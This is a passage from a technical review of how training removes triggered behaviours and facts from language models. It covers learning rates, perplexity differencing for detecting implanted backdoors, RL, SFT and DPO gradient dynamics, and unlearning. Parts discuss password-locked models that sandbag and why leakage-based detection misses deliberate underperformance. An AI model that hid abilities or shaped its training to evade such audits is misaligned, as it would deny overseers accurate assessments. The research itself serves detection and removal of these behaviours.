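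When a high rate removed the behaviour, a rate N times lower (with N between 6 and 30) sometimes failed to remove it even after 6N times as many steps. For example, if 100 steps were enough at the high rate, a rate ten times lower should take about 1,000 steps, but 6,000 might not be enough. In some settings, even 50N times as many steps weren't enough. Repeated runs of the same setting could differ by a factor of nearly four, which is too little to explain the largest gaps.

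*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training away one implanted trigger in Llama 3.1 8B also made the others less effective, and that this effect grew steadily with the learning rate. Statements such as "this behaviour survived 1,000 steps of safety training" therefore mean little without the learning rate, and comparisons of how much training it takes to remove a behaviour should use the best learning rate for each model.

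High learning rates can also damage useful abilities. In the Qwen experiments, training on about 40 good answers to the relevant tests often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour. The high rate had apparently suppressed those abilities rather than erased them.

### Comparing likelihoods under two models

So far the triggered behaviour has had an average rate close to zero, but implanted behaviours often leak into unrelated text. Perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, uses this leakage to find them. A tester takes about 10,000 three-word-piece openings from web pages, code and other general text, and has the altered model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The tester then computes

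perplexity under a reference model − perplexity under the altered model

for each continuation, and reads those with the largest differences. The reference can be the same model before the alteration, or even an unrelated one.

The altered model's perplexity alone can't show whether the alteration made a text likely, because some text is common everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard copyright notice has a perplexity of 1.2 under both the altered model and the reference, while a leaked sentence of 40 tokens has a perplexity of 1.5 under the altered model and 20 under the reference. Ranking by the altered model's perplexity would put the copyright notice first. Ranking by the difference between the models puts the leaked sentence first, because its difference is 18.5 and the notice's is 0. The altered model gives the leaked sentence about 10⁴⁵ times the probability that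 the reference does. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice answers relies on a similar comparison.

A behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 may look negligible, but if the reference model shows it in only one in a billion, the altered model is 100,000 times more likely to produce it. That difference would be strong evidence that training taught the model the behaviour, though it wouldn't show how often the behaviour appears after the trigger.

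For the large majority of 76 altered models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the 100 highest-ranked continuations contained text that revealed the altered behaviour, including behaviours that were supposed to appear only after a trigger. When the triggered output was an exact sentence, that sentence usually ranked first. Using unrelated reference models worked nearly as often as using the original ones. On AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, an auditing agent that could read the top-ranked continuations identified the behaviour 73% of the time on average.

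The method failed on Taylor and colleagues' locked models. In one case it found a habit of using double negatives, which they had added as a distraction, but missed the sandbagging. A deliberately wrong answer may look like an ordinary mistake, so sandbagging is probably less distinctive in a model's text than a hostile phrase is. A low difference is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

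### From implanted behaviours to ordinary training

Implanted behaviours prove that a behaviour can be very rare on average and still occur nearly 100% of the time when its trigger is present. This is true however the model acquired the behaviour. But implanting a behaviour can't show how often ordinary training produces one, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* also says of *Sleeper Agents*.

Findings about how easily implanted behaviours can be elicited or removed are also hard to generalise. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models had recently been trained on good answers, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to restore. In a toy task with small models, they compared locks added by fine-tuning with locks present from the start of training. Locks present from the start took two to four times as much data to undo, though still not much. The password examples may matter too.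 In tests on Qwen3-32B, a hidden mathematical ability was easier to restore when the training had included a password that unlocked it, and harder when fewer of the training examples contained the password.

Roger and Greenblatt think a model that deliberately hid its abilities might need fewer demonstrations, because more capable models generally learn faster. But it might also influence what it learned from them, for instance by improving only on tasks like the ones in training. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model may have to reason about when to underperform, which could give it away if testers can read its reasoning. Their own models didn't need to do this because they had learned the rule directly.

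The leakage result is probably the least transferable. Narrow fine-tuning can make a model repeat its training material in irrelevant places, but a behaviour that arose gradually among many others might leave a much fainter trace. In one group of altered models, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned invented names from the training documents. Perplexity differencing has worked once on a model that nobody had deliberately given a hidden behaviour. When researchers compared the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B with its base model, the top continuations often contained Chinese legal and political framing. They didn't find the same pattern in the other Qwen models they tested.

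## What one training step does to likely and unlikely answers

The experiments with triggers counted training steps, but steps differ in how far they lower an unwanted answer's probability. The effect depends on the training method and on how likely the answer already is. Some common methods barely change the probability of an answer that is already rare. Others keep lowering it but can distort the probabilities of other answers. In this section, prior likelihood means the probability of an answer to one fixed prompt just before a training step, and ease of removal means how far the step lowers that probability.

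### A model with two answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, an unwanted one with probability p and a wanted one with probability 1 − p. A single adjustable number, the logit z, sets the probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which means z = log(p/(1 − p)).

The logit is the log-odds of the unwanted answer. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, repeatedly moves z in the direction that improves some objective, at a speed proportional to the objective's slope (its gradient). If the steps are small, we can treat the movement as continuous and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The speed depends on the objective:

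- Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with a reward of 1 for the wanted answer and 0 for the unwanted one, raises the expected reward, 1 − p. Its slope is −p(1 − p), so z falls at rate p(1 − p).
- Supervised fine-tuning on wanted answers raises log(1 − p). Its slope is −p, so z falls at rate p.
- A direct penalty lowers log p. The slope of log p is 1 − p, so z falls at rate 1 − p.

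A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. When p is small, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning therefore both lower p at a rate of about p², so 1/p grows by about 1 per unit of time. Lowering p from 1% to 0.1% raises 1/p from 100 to 1,000, which takes about 900 units, and lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000. Under the direct penalty, p falls at a rate of about p, so it declines exponentially and every tenfold reduction takes 2.3 units.

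The table gives the exact times, including those for an unwanted answer that starts out very likely.

| Fall in p | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 50% | 108 | 5.6 | 103 |
| 50% to 1% | 108 | 103 | 5.6 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 905 | 902 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,005 | 9,002 | 2.3 |

This is an illustration, not a result about large models, which have billions of weights and share them between prompts. It does show why "harder to train away" means little until we name the training method. A likelier behaviour has further to fall, so we compare how far each step moves the log-odds. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning moves a likely behaviour faster than an unlikely one, and the direct penalty does the opposite. Reinforcement learning is fastest at 50% and slow near 0% and 100%.

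*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains the difference between the first two columns. Supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward for the right token is divided by that token's current probability. If that probability is 1%, the division makes the update 100 times larger. Wrong tokens get no penalty and become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

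### When reinforcement learning runs out of signal

The slow ends of the reinforcement learning column are a special case of a theorem about language models in general. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that, for any one prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the logits are to the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. In the two-answer model σ² is p(1 − p), exactly the rate at which the logit moves. If nearly all answers earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, however bad that reward is.

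They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the time it takes to make the right answer near-certain grows at least as fast as 1/σ² under reinforcement learning, but only as fast as log(1/σ) under supervised fine-tuning. The first row of the table has the same pattern. If the unwanted answer started at 99.99% instead of 99%, reaching 50% would take about 10,000 units of reinforcement learning and about 10 of supervised fine-tuning.

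Razin and colleagues then looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three contained many prompts for which nearly all the model's answers earned the same low reward. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and how much training changed its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

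Reinforcement learning failed on some of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models because the models never sampled a good answer, but it can also stall when sampling isn't the problem. Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. When the right label started out very unlikely, reinforcement learning still made almost no progress in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward. So the problem is partly in the objective, which weights each answer by its probability. Higher learning rates didn't help on the text datasets, because they enlarge the updates from all prompts alike. Starting with a short round of supervised fine-tuning was more effective. On NarrativeQA, when that round used 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual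 steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full round.

A model can also get stuck during training, because a behaviour that has become nearly certain is hard for the same kind of training to undo. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) rewarded models for succeeding at a task and gave a separate reward for using a fallback when they couldn't. In some runs, the model ended up always using the fallback, and by then the gradient towards success had almost vanished.

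Rare unwanted answers are also hard to train away because they are seldom sampled. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, draws several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. *ANCORA* (2026) calculates that when valid answers have a probability of 1 in 256, about 97% of groups of eight contain none. By the same arithmetic, an unwanted answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only 0.08% of groups. GRPO also divides the scores by the spread within the group, which gives each of those few groups more weight, but the average update still shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability.

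The reward for a rare answer therefore hardly matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a linear model with exact gradients that giving the wrong reward to sufficiently unlikely answers barely changes what the model learns. The threshold for "sufficiently unlikely" shrinks exponentially with training time. If we set the constants in their bound to 1, the unwanted answers would need a combined probability below about one in a million to guarantee that the resulting distributions differ by at most 1%. Because 1% is about 10,000 times larger than one in a million, the probability of the rare answers could still change by a large factor. But the result does imply that a developer could reward a very rare behaviour by mistake and end up with nearly the same model as if they had correctly punished it.

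Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, compared standard reinforcement learning with their own method, which is close to the direct penalty. Their method trains a second model to find bad answers that the main model is still relatively likely to give, then lowers the main model's log-probability of those answers. They trained the small model DistilGPT2 on one prompt with answers of at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of answers containing words from a list, mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With the same number of samples, their method kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical under all methods, so tracking reward alone would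 not have revealed the difference.

The experiment fits the two-answer model well, but it is almost as small as that model. The direct penalty also requires somebody to find the bad answers, which the two-answer model leaves out. Once those answers are rare, sampling from the language model being trained won't produce them, so Zhao and colleagues needed a second model.

### Where the lost probability goes

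When there are only two possible answers, any probability that a training step takes from the unwanted one goes to the wanted one. When there are many, most of that probability can go to the answer that was already most likely, and other good answers may lose more probability than the unwanted one does. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

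It follows from the softmax function, which language models use to turn logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all answers j).

Suppose a training step of size η lowers the log-probability of an unwanted answer u. The slope of log p_u is 1 − p_u with respect to its own logit and −pᵢ with respect to any other. The step therefore lowers the logit of u by η(1 − p_u) and raises every other logit by ηpᵢ, so the likeliest answers get the biggest boost. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, a small step changes the probability of every other answer by a relative amount of

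η × (pᵢ + p_u − S), where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities.

An answer gains only if pᵢ + p_u is greater than S. If one answer dominates, S is large and only that answer gains. If all answers are equally likely, they all gain except u.

In this example, a model gives answer A with 90% probability, B with 9% and C with 1%. The table shows the result of one training step with η = 1 that penalises C, and of one that penalises A instead.

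| Answer | Before | After penalising C | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| B | 9% | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| C | 1% | 0.16% | 1.09% |

Penalising C makes it about six times less likely. But C loses only 0.8 percentage points while B loses 4.7, and A gains everything they lose. If B was the best answer and A was mediocre, or worse than C, the step made the model worse. Penalising A doesn't have this side effect, but it also changes A's probability very little.

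Ren and Sutherland proved that a training step that penalises an answer always lowers that answer's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other answer. In a simulation with 50 possible answers, they penalised one with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The most likely answer became more likely and all the others became less likely, including several that had been fairly likely. When they penalised the most likely answer, its probability moved mainly to the next most likely ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced these cases.

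### Squeezing in preference training

DPO, the training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that Arora and colleagues used, is especially prone to squeezing. In the two-answer model, DPO lowers the logit at rate β(1 − a), where β is a constant the developer chooses, and a starts at one half and approaches one as the log-odds move away from their starting value. Because this rate doesn't depend on p, DPO avoids the stall that affects reinforcement learning, but it also pushes hard on rejected answers that were very unlikely to begin with. Rejected answers are often this unlikely, because people or other models usually wrote the answers in the training pairs.

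Ren and Sutherland trained six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the log-probability of various answers to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, all of these answers became less likely, including the preferred ones and paraphrases of them. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each point in each preferred answer. In one experiment this total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

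They also tested a counterintuitive remedy. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that DPO would start by penalising likely answers instead of unlikely ones. This weakened the squeezing. Before DPO, the model's answers won 47% of comparisons with those of a model trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 60% when Claude 3 Haiku was. Making unwanted answers more likely first can therefore improve the final model, though the comparisons measured overall quality, not how often each model gave the rejected kind of answer.

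Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, took the opposite approach with a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images. They reduced the weight of a rejected answer as it became less likely, until it had almost no influence. Their model scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice test MMBench. Ordinary DPO scored 84.9%, no better than the model before training. They also changed the supervised stage, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain. Reducing the weight in this way is sensible for image captions but could be a bad choice for a dangerous behaviour, because the method is designed to stop training against the behaviour once it is rare.

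DPO might not make the rejected answer less likely, because the gap it rewards can grow while both answers become more likely. If the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 3 and the log-probability of the rejected answer rises by 1, the gap grows by 2, but the rejected answer becomes 2.7 times as likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* warns that margin-based training can therefore make unsafe answers more likely.

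### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

The answers that reinforcement learning penalises are usually likely ones, because the model produced them. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a few tokens share nearly all the probability and one of them is penalised, the probability it loses goes mainly to the others in that group. This is a fairly mild form of squeezing, because several alternatives remain likely.

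Lowering an error's probability is harsher on rare alternatives than on likely ones. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the error's probability times its own. In the three-answer example, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for C and 1 for A and B pushes the logits in exactly the same direction as the direct penalty, but 100 times more slowly. B still loses probability to A even though the two earn the same reward.

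Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that this is why reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems on the first try without widening the range of problems it can solve in many tries. They applied GRPO to two Qwen2.5-Math models and counted how many competition problems each solved at least once in 128 attempts. Averaged over five competitions, the share fell from 40% to between 36% and 37% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, depending on the size of the training set. It rose from 35% to between 47% and 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the smaller model's probabilities were more concentrated before training.

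That is possible, but their more direct measurements give it little support. After GRPO, the average log-probability of the temperature-zero answers rose only from −124.3 to −122.4 on one competition, a much smaller change than Ren and Sutherland saw in preference training. On another competition, the figures for three training methods agree to seven decimal places, which looks like an error. The similarity between a model's sampled solutions, which squeezing should increase, went from 88.3 to 88.2. The smaller model's fall is also only about five problems in 150.

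### How training on one prompt changes the answers to another

In the two-answer model, the only way to make a rare answer rarer is to train on that prompt. Real models share their weights across prompts and answers, so training on one example also moves others. For a small step, Ren and Sutherland write the change in log-probabilities on a second prompt as roughly

−(learning rate) × normalisation × similarity × gap.

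The gap is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the training target on the first prompt. Similarity measures how much the two examples depend on the same weights, and normalisation accounts for probabilities having to sum to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same breakdown to supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

Similarity can make removal much faster than the two-answer model suggests. In Shang and colleagues' linear model, each answer pushes on another's logit in proportion to its own probability and to the similarity between the two. Suppose one unwanted answer has a probability of one in a million, and a second has a probability of 10% and is half as similar to the first as the first is to itself. If both earn the same low reward, the common answer pushes the rare one's logit down 50,000 times as hard as the rare answer's own samples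 do. Training may therefore remove a rare behaviour along with a common one it resembles but leave an equally rare behaviour that resembles nothing else, so their prior likelihoods would not predict which one disappears.

The same mechanism can also make an unwanted answer more likely. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on preferred answers alone, the rejected answers to the same prompts became slightly more likely at first, because they resembled the preferred ones, and became less likely only later. The models also kept growing more likely to answer a question with the preferred answer to a different question in the training set. Ren and Sutherland think this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts that belong to another question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, where a model refuses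 harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

The pirate answers that removed the hostile phrase from the larger Llama models created a large gap in the formula. The resulting change could carry over to prompts with the trigger through their similarity to the training prompts. Normal answers created almost no gap, so there was little change to carry over. But the gap can't fully explain the results, because normal answers mostly worked on one model and pirate answers failed on another.

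## Unlearning facts that a model saw often or seldom

A fact can come up in many contexts, but developers can train against it in only some of them, so removing it depends on how far the effect of each training step carries over to other prompts. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found that facts a model saw more often were harder to unlearn, mainly when the test put the fact in a different context from the unlearning data. Here, prior likelihood means how often a fact appeared in training, which is only indirect evidence of the model's probabilities, and ease of removal means how far accuracy falls after a given amount of unlearning.

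### Three ways to train against an answer

Training works by lowering a quantity called the loss. Krishnan and colleagues added two losses together. One pushed the model away from the target facts, and the other was the ordinary prediction loss on a separate set of facts, which was meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They tried three versions of the first loss, for a question x with the correct answer y:

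- Gradient ascent uses log P(y | x). This is the direct penalty from the two-answer model, and it has no lower limit.
- SimNPO, a variant of DPO with a rejected answer but no preferred one, uses −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/N) × log P(y | x)). N is the number of tokens in the answer, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).
- Refusal training uses −log P("I don't know" | x). This is supervised fine-tuning with a refusal as the wanted answer.

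The SimNPO loss depends on the answer's perplexity, because (1/N) × log P(y | x) is minus the logarithm of the perplexity. Differentiating the loss shows that it pushes the average log-probability per token down with a strength of

2/(1 + perplexity^β).

At a perplexity of 1 the strength is 1, the same as for gradient ascent on that average. At a perplexity of 1,000 it is 0.67 if β = 0.1 and 0.002 if β = 1. A large β therefore weakens training once the model assigns the answer a low probability. Krishnan and colleagues used β = 0.1 in all but one set of experiments, so their SimNPO was mostly a slightly weaker gradient ascent. The agreement between the two methods is therefore not very strong confirmation. Both were also hard to tune on a large model, where they caused collapse more often than effective forgetting.

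### Ten thousand invented people

In the controlled experiment, Krishnan and colleagues generated biographies of 10,000 fictional people, each giving a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained four GPT-2-style models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on this text. One sixth of the people formed the frequent group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often, with the wording resampled each time. Another sixth formed the infrequent group. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, none of whom were in these two groups.

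After 100 passes through the data, the models completed biographies with close to 99% accuracy. They answered questions about both groups with about 80% accuracy, although they had learned to do so sooner for the frequent group. (Accuracy here measures how much of the correct wording the answer contains.)

Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn one attribute for one group, using only questions and answers. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the questions fell at similar rates for both groups, to below 20%. But the model that had unlearned the frequent group kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy at completing that group's biographies than the model that had unlearned the infrequent group. They found a similar pattern with SimNPO, other attributes and larger models.

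So frequency had little effect on suppression in the context used for unlearning, but a large effect on how well the suppression carried over to another context. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that both groups of facts were equally forgotten. They couldn't have predicted the difference from accuracy before unlearning either, because it was about the same for both groups. Part of the fall in accuracy on questions may also have come from damage to the model's ability to answer questions. Accuracy on questions about people outside the unlearning data fell by about 25%, while accuracy at completing their biographies fell by only about 10%.

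Over 100 passes, the models saw even the biographies in the infrequent group at least 100 times each, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a fact that appears only once or twice, as somebody's phone number might.

Refusal training was an exception. It taught the models to answer the target questions with "I don't know", but accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group. Frequency had no effect because almost nothing was removed outside the questions. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorised the phrase as a new response, because it had never appeared in their pretraining text.

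Larger models lost more of their accuracy on the target questions but kept more of the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that facts become harder to erase as models grow. However, they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the two smaller models and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the two larger ones, and gave slightly more weight to protecting other facts in the larger ones. Low learning rates also made triggered behaviours harder to remove, so the difference in learning rate may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

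### Capitals, authors and other real facts

Krishnan and colleagues then used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as China and Beijing, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. They split the facts of each kind into three groups by this count, trained the model to unlearn either the most or the least frequent group, and used the middle group to protect its other knowledge. The table shows the median counts.

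| Kind of fact | Infrequent group | Frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

Two tests measured how well the model retained each fact. In the first, the model answered a reworded version of the question. For a similar loss of general ability, its accuracy fell less on frequent facts than on infrequent ones. In the second, the model saw a question with its answer and judged whether the answer was true or false. Even when the model had stopped giving the frequent facts in its answers, its true/false score on them stayed at or above 99%. Its score on infrequent facts fell further.

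The true/false test may exaggerate how much the model retains. It presented only correct answers, so a model that tends to reply "true" to everything would also score well. This tendency can't fully explain the result, because it would also have kept scores high on the infrequent facts.

The results for books were also less consistent than the others. Krishnan and colleagues report a clear advantage for infrequent authors only in generated answers with gradient ascent, and only in the true/false test with refusal training. This may be because books had the smallest ratio between the two groups.

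Refusal training made OLMo forget infrequent capitals faster than frequent ones on both tests, whereas it showed no effect of frequency in the small models. This fits the explanation for the small models, since OLMo's pretraining data almost certainly contained "I don't know" many times, which would let the model connect the phrase with not knowing something.

If the count itself determined how hard a fact is to unlearn, it would also predict differences between kinds of fact. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, are in the infrequent group with a count of 44,341, about twice the median for the frequent authors. Aruba's capital would then be harder to unlearn than a typical frequent author. The experiments can't test this because Krishnan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of fact.

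### Whether frequency stands in for likelihood

A model can recall two facts equally accurately before unlearning but assign them different likelihoods. At temperature zero, it gives the correct answer whether that answer's probability is 95% or 99.9%, but the log-odds are 2.9 and 6.9. Suppose that unlearning on questions lowers the log-odds of completing a biography correctly by 4 in both cases. The first probability falls to 26% and the second only to 95%, so the model would usually lose the first fact and keep the second.

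These numbers are invented, but a similar effect could explain the gap between the two groups of biographies. Accuracy at completing them started near its maximum, where differences in log-odds barely change it. Frequency predicted removal better than accuracy did, but this is not evidence that frequency predicts removal better than probability does. To compare frequency with probability, researchers would need to measure each fact's log-probability before unlearning.

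Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, came closer to doing this for individual facts. They added small random changes to a model's weights and measured how much the log-probability of each answer changed. Their score is the size of the average, over many random changes, of

the sum over tokens of (log p − log p′)/log p,

where p is a token's probability before the change and p′ its probability afterwards. They expected answers with low scores to be harder to unlearn. On two benchmarks, with ten examples each, the scores matched the number of updates that unlearning took. Different unlearning methods also ranked the examples in much the same order.

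They then compared groups of 40 examples from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. The average score was 0.25 for frequent examples and 0.64 for infrequent ones, which suggests that frequent ones are harder to unlearn. Some of this difference may come from the length of the examples, because the score is a sum over tokens. The frequent example they print has seven words, and the infrequent one is more than twice as long.

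The comparison by initial probability should be direct evidence about the removal hypothesis, but the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, likely answers had lower scores and so resisted unlearning more. In the table, likely answers have the higher average score, 0.77 compared with 0.35 for unlikely ones.

The table is more plausible given how the score works. The score divides by the log-probability, which gets closer to zero as an answer becomes more likely. Feng and colleagues argue instead that the divisor is larger for a likely answer, which makes its score smaller. If a token's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.998, its log-probability changes by 100%, compared with only 0.3% for a fall from 0.5 to 0.499. The score can therefore make likely text look fragile just because it is likely, so neither version of the result is good evidence about how initial probability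 affects removal.

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) measured perplexity before unlearning, but for a different purpose. It trained vision-language models on 20 to 200 questions about one invented person. Up to a point, more questions led to much better recall. With too few questions, a model never learns the facts properly, and an unlearning test may then count facts the model hardly knew as forgotten.

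### Whether frequency stands in for memorisation

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the exact wording. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, measured memorisation as the share of a text's tokens that the model ranks first, given the tokens before them. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model scores about 33% on text it has never seen. They took 32 passages of 200 tokens that the model was known to reproduce, and applied gradient ascent until the average score fell to that level. Five passages still scored above 60%, while eight had fallen below 10%.

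These passages probably all started near the maximum score, since similar sets of 16 passages averaged about 94% before unlearning. Texts with nearly the same visible memorisation can therefore respond very differently to the same training. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou don't report whether the surviving passages were the ones the model originally found most likely. Some may have survived because they contain common phrases that the model could predict anyway.

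They suggest concentrating on whichever passages currently score highest. In tests with 32 passages, this reduced the average number that ended with scores of 15% or less, or 60% or more, from 9.4 to 2.2. Very low scores are also a problem because a text to which the model assigns an unusually low probability stands out from ordinary text. In one test, gradient ascent made it easier to tell which texts had been in the training data.

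*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines memorisation in a way that separates it more sharply from frequency. An example's score is the probability that a model gets it right after training on it, minus the probability after training on everything else. If a model can answer that Montreal is in Canada 99% of the time, whether or not one particular document was in its training data, that document's score is zero. If a model gives somebody's phone number correctly 90% of the time after seeing the only document that contains it, and never otherwise, that document's score is 0.9.

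*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* predicts that high-scoring examples are harder to unlearn. This only appears to contradict the finding about frequency, because the two claims concern different goals. To remove the influence of one document about Montreal, a developer has to match a model that never saw that document, and the original model already does. Removing the fact itself requires undoing the effect of every document that implies it. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that unlearning one text had little effect on what models had learned from 50 similar ones, so a fact stated in many places could easily survive an attempt to remove one statement of it.

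How often a model must see a text to memorise it also depends on the model's size. *Hubble* (2025) compared models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on the same 500 billion tokens, and the larger one memorised texts after fewer repetitions. The same number of repetitions may therefore make a text much more likely under a larger model.

In the experiment with invented people, the frequent biographies also had more varied wording, because Krishnan and colleagues redrew the wording for each copy. This variety may have helped the frequent facts to survive, since they tested the models on new wordings. But *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that models usually unlearned facts more effectively after learning them from several paraphrases instead of one. If that applies here, the variety made the frequent facts easier to remove, and repetition alone would have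 had a larger effect than the experiment showed. Repeating some biographies ten times word for word would separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

### Whether frequency stands in for connections to other knowledge

Facts that appear frequently in training data are often connected to many others. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France has probably also learned about French presidents, embassies and museums in Paris, and these could help it work out the capital after unlearning.

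In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for signs that a fact would be hard to unlearn. They identified the internal connections that mattered most for each answer in TOFU, and scored each answer by whether its connections looked more like those of facts that had survived trial runs of unlearning or those of facts that hadn't. The average measure of successful unlearning fell from 57.8 to 43.7 when they chose facts with high difficulty scores, and rose to 61.1 when they chose facts with low scores. Easy facts relied on a small set of heavily shared connections in the earlier parts of the model, while hard ones used a wider variety, often closer to the output.

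Unlearning the hard facts also did slightly more damage to the model's other knowledge, as one would expect if they were more entangled with it. But the score measures connections between parts of a network, which aren't the same as connections between facts. Cheng and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.27 between their difficulty score and Feng and colleagues'. Facts that score as harder on one tend to score as slightly easier on the other, so at least one of the two can't be a good general measure of difficulty.

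Facts learned in pretraining should be more connected to other knowledge than facts added by fine-tuning. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning the two kinds of fact in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that processes images. They made it unlearn facts about either 50 fictional people, learned in fine-tuning, or 20 celebrities, learned well in pretraining. Unlearning the fictional people lowered its score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

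That difference may have another cause. Kawakami and colleagues mention using LoRA only for the experiments with fictional people. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. If they changed all the weights to unlearn the celebrities, that alone could have done more damage.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using LoRA throughout. With NPO, a method closely related to SimNPO, accuracy on the invented, fine-tuned facts plummeted within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real, pretrained facts fell much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, partly because some methods barely removed anything and others made the model collapse.

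Chew and colleagues used the same training settings for both kinds of knowledge. They also show that the ranking of two unlearning methods can reverse when the learning rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the size of the gap may also depend on the settings. The comparison doesn't isolate connectedness, because famous landmarks appear in far more training examples and in more varied pictures than invented ones, and the model learned about them earlier.

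Their theoretical argument concentrates on damage to other knowledge. If fine-tuning added a fact, restoring the earlier weights removes it without making the model any worse than it was before fine-tuning. For a pretrained fact, suppose that unlearning must lower the model's score on the fact by γ, and that moving the weights by one unit changes this score by at most K. The weights must then move by at least γ/K. Suppose also that moving them a distance d lowers the score on other knowledge by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, where μ measures how quickly the damage grows and ε₀ limits any initial improvement. If γ/K is greater than 2ε₀/μ, unlearning lowers the score on other knowledge by at least

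μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K.

If the score is a log-probability, a likelier fact's score has further to fall, so its γ is larger. The minimum damage then grows roughly with the square of that distance, which would support a version of the removal hypothesis in which difficulty is measured by damage rather than training steps. But the argument assumes that moving the weights far enough in any direction harms other knowledge. This is close to assuming that the fact is entangled with everything else, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong.

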